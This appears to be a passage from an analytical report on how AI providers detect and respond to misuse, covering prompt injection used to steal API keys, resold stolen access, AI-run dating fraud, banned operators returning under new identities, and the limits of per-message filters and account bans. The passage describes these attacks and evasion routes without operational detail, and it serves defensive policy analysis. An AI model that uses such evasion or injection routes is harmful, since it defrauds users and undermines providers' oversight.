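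Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to steal keys from services that pass customers' requests on to AI models. The searches of public web pages had found no confirmed victim of this kind. Anthropic doesn't name the companies, so its report is hard to check, and it doesn't say that anyone bought the method. The man who attacked the thirty companies seems to have found one approach that worked and adapted it slightly for each target.

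The report says more about how long operations ran than about how quickly Anthropic noticed them:

| Operation | Known duration | Anthropic's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves using a victim's AI key | About three weeks | Banned accounts, contacted victims and authorities | No return reported |
| Political hacker using stolen keys | A month | Disrupted the campaign | No return reported |
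| Dating apps with AI posing as people | At least two weeks in April 2026 | Banned accounts, told other AI companies | No return reported |
| Reseller serving scientists in regions Anthropic excludes | Not reported | Banned accounts in May 2026 | Back within days |
| Mass copying of Claude's answers, attributed to Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Banned nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved to other accounts |

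A month was long enough for the political hacker to get into at least 14 of 42 targets.

The dating apps show why a filter that checks one message at a time can miss a fraud. The operators used more than 4,700 AI characters to talk to at least 25,000 people, while advertising the service as fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign that the other person didn't know he was talking to a machine. An investigator had to look at the whole operation to see the deception.

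Providers also see more of a crime's preparation than its results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in Cambodia that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI based that estimate mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify it independently.

### What happens after a ban

The reseller's case provides the most useful timeline. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request from one of the reseller's customers, and Anthropic finished investigating and banned the accounts that month. The operator returned within days and was working under new identities within weeks.

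Suppose each investigation takes 20 days and a banned operator needs four days to return. He then has access for 20 of every 24 days, or 83% of the time. If the provider recognises him within two days of each return, his access falls to two days in six, or 33%. A provider may therefore gain more from recognising banned customers quickly than from speeding up its first investigation. Anthropic says it uses its findings to look for new accounts belonging to the same people.

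The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, but the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. By comparison, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

Some people move to another company's model instead. In the February report, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. His later requests suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned after an earlier disruption and seemed to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. These people weren't selling exploits, but a seller who loses an account has the same options.

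Website seizures and forum closures have a longer history in ordinary cybercrime. An eleven-year study of Hack Forums by Akyazi, cited by Jeannot and colleagues, found that supply of and demand for malware disguises stayed stable even after police or others took down major marketplaces.

A closure may still hinder a seller who stays in business, because he has to set up a new website, arrange payments again and replace lost customers. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of dull administrative work a major obstacle to growth in cybercrime. Microsoft's seizure of a Storm-2139 website reportedly set the group's members against each other, but nobody has published figures for the group's sales before and after the seizure.

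Shutting down a forum can also make monitoring harder if its members move to closed channels, as Bitsight thinks some people discussing ransomware did. If discussion of jailbreaks fell after a seizure, outsiders would struggle to tell whether people had given up or moved somewhere more private.

### Models, accounts and agents beyond a provider's reach

Account bans do little to stop criminals who run a cheap open-weight model or buy resold access to a commercial one. When someone runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, its developer sees none of the traffic and has no account to close.

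A company that builds its agent on an open-weight model is in a better position, because it can put a separate filter in front of the model and update the filter as often as it likes. Peng and colleagues protected two open-weight models this way. Such a filter protects the company's agent from some attacks, but a criminal running the same model at home would leave it out.

Resold access often comes from stolen keys, so the provider sees a real customer's account. The political hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, and METR took three weeks to notice that its key had been stolen because heavy use was normal. Replacing a key may not end the theft. Anthropic describes criminals who offered cheap AI access and gave customers software that stole their logins. When a victim reset an account, the software stole the new login too, so the owner had to clean the computer before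 resetting the account.

Monitoring also can't update an agent that a customer keeps running on an older model. An older model may be less useful to a criminal but easier to hijack through prompt injection. Anthropic has put its strictest biology filters on its most capable models, reasoning that older ones give a would-be attacker less help, but this reasoning doesn't apply to injection. The provider can warn customers, or retire the old model and risk breaking their products.

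### The privacy cost

Monitoring the traffic to a model exposes innocent people's conversations as well as criminals'. Anthropic's staff investigated the dating apps by examining a sample of the chats, and in some of them victims had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The victims thought they were confiding in another person and did not know that an AI company could see their messages. They had no say in the investigation, though it probably protected many others like them.

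Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to want this, but the reseller banned in May used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic argues that providers of advanced biological capabilities need to retain some data and verify who their users are. The argument is strongest for rare requests that could lead to mass deaths. It is much weaker for everyday scams, because keeping everyone's conversations would sacrifice a lot of privacy to catch people who can switch to an open-weight model.

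Providers can reduce the intrusion by having software check first and staff read only what it flags, though most flags may still involve innocent users. They may not need to read anything to detect the use of stolen keys. A spending alert or limit, which needs only the billing records the provider already keeps, could have caught the theft from the three Mexican developers long before their bill reached $82,000.
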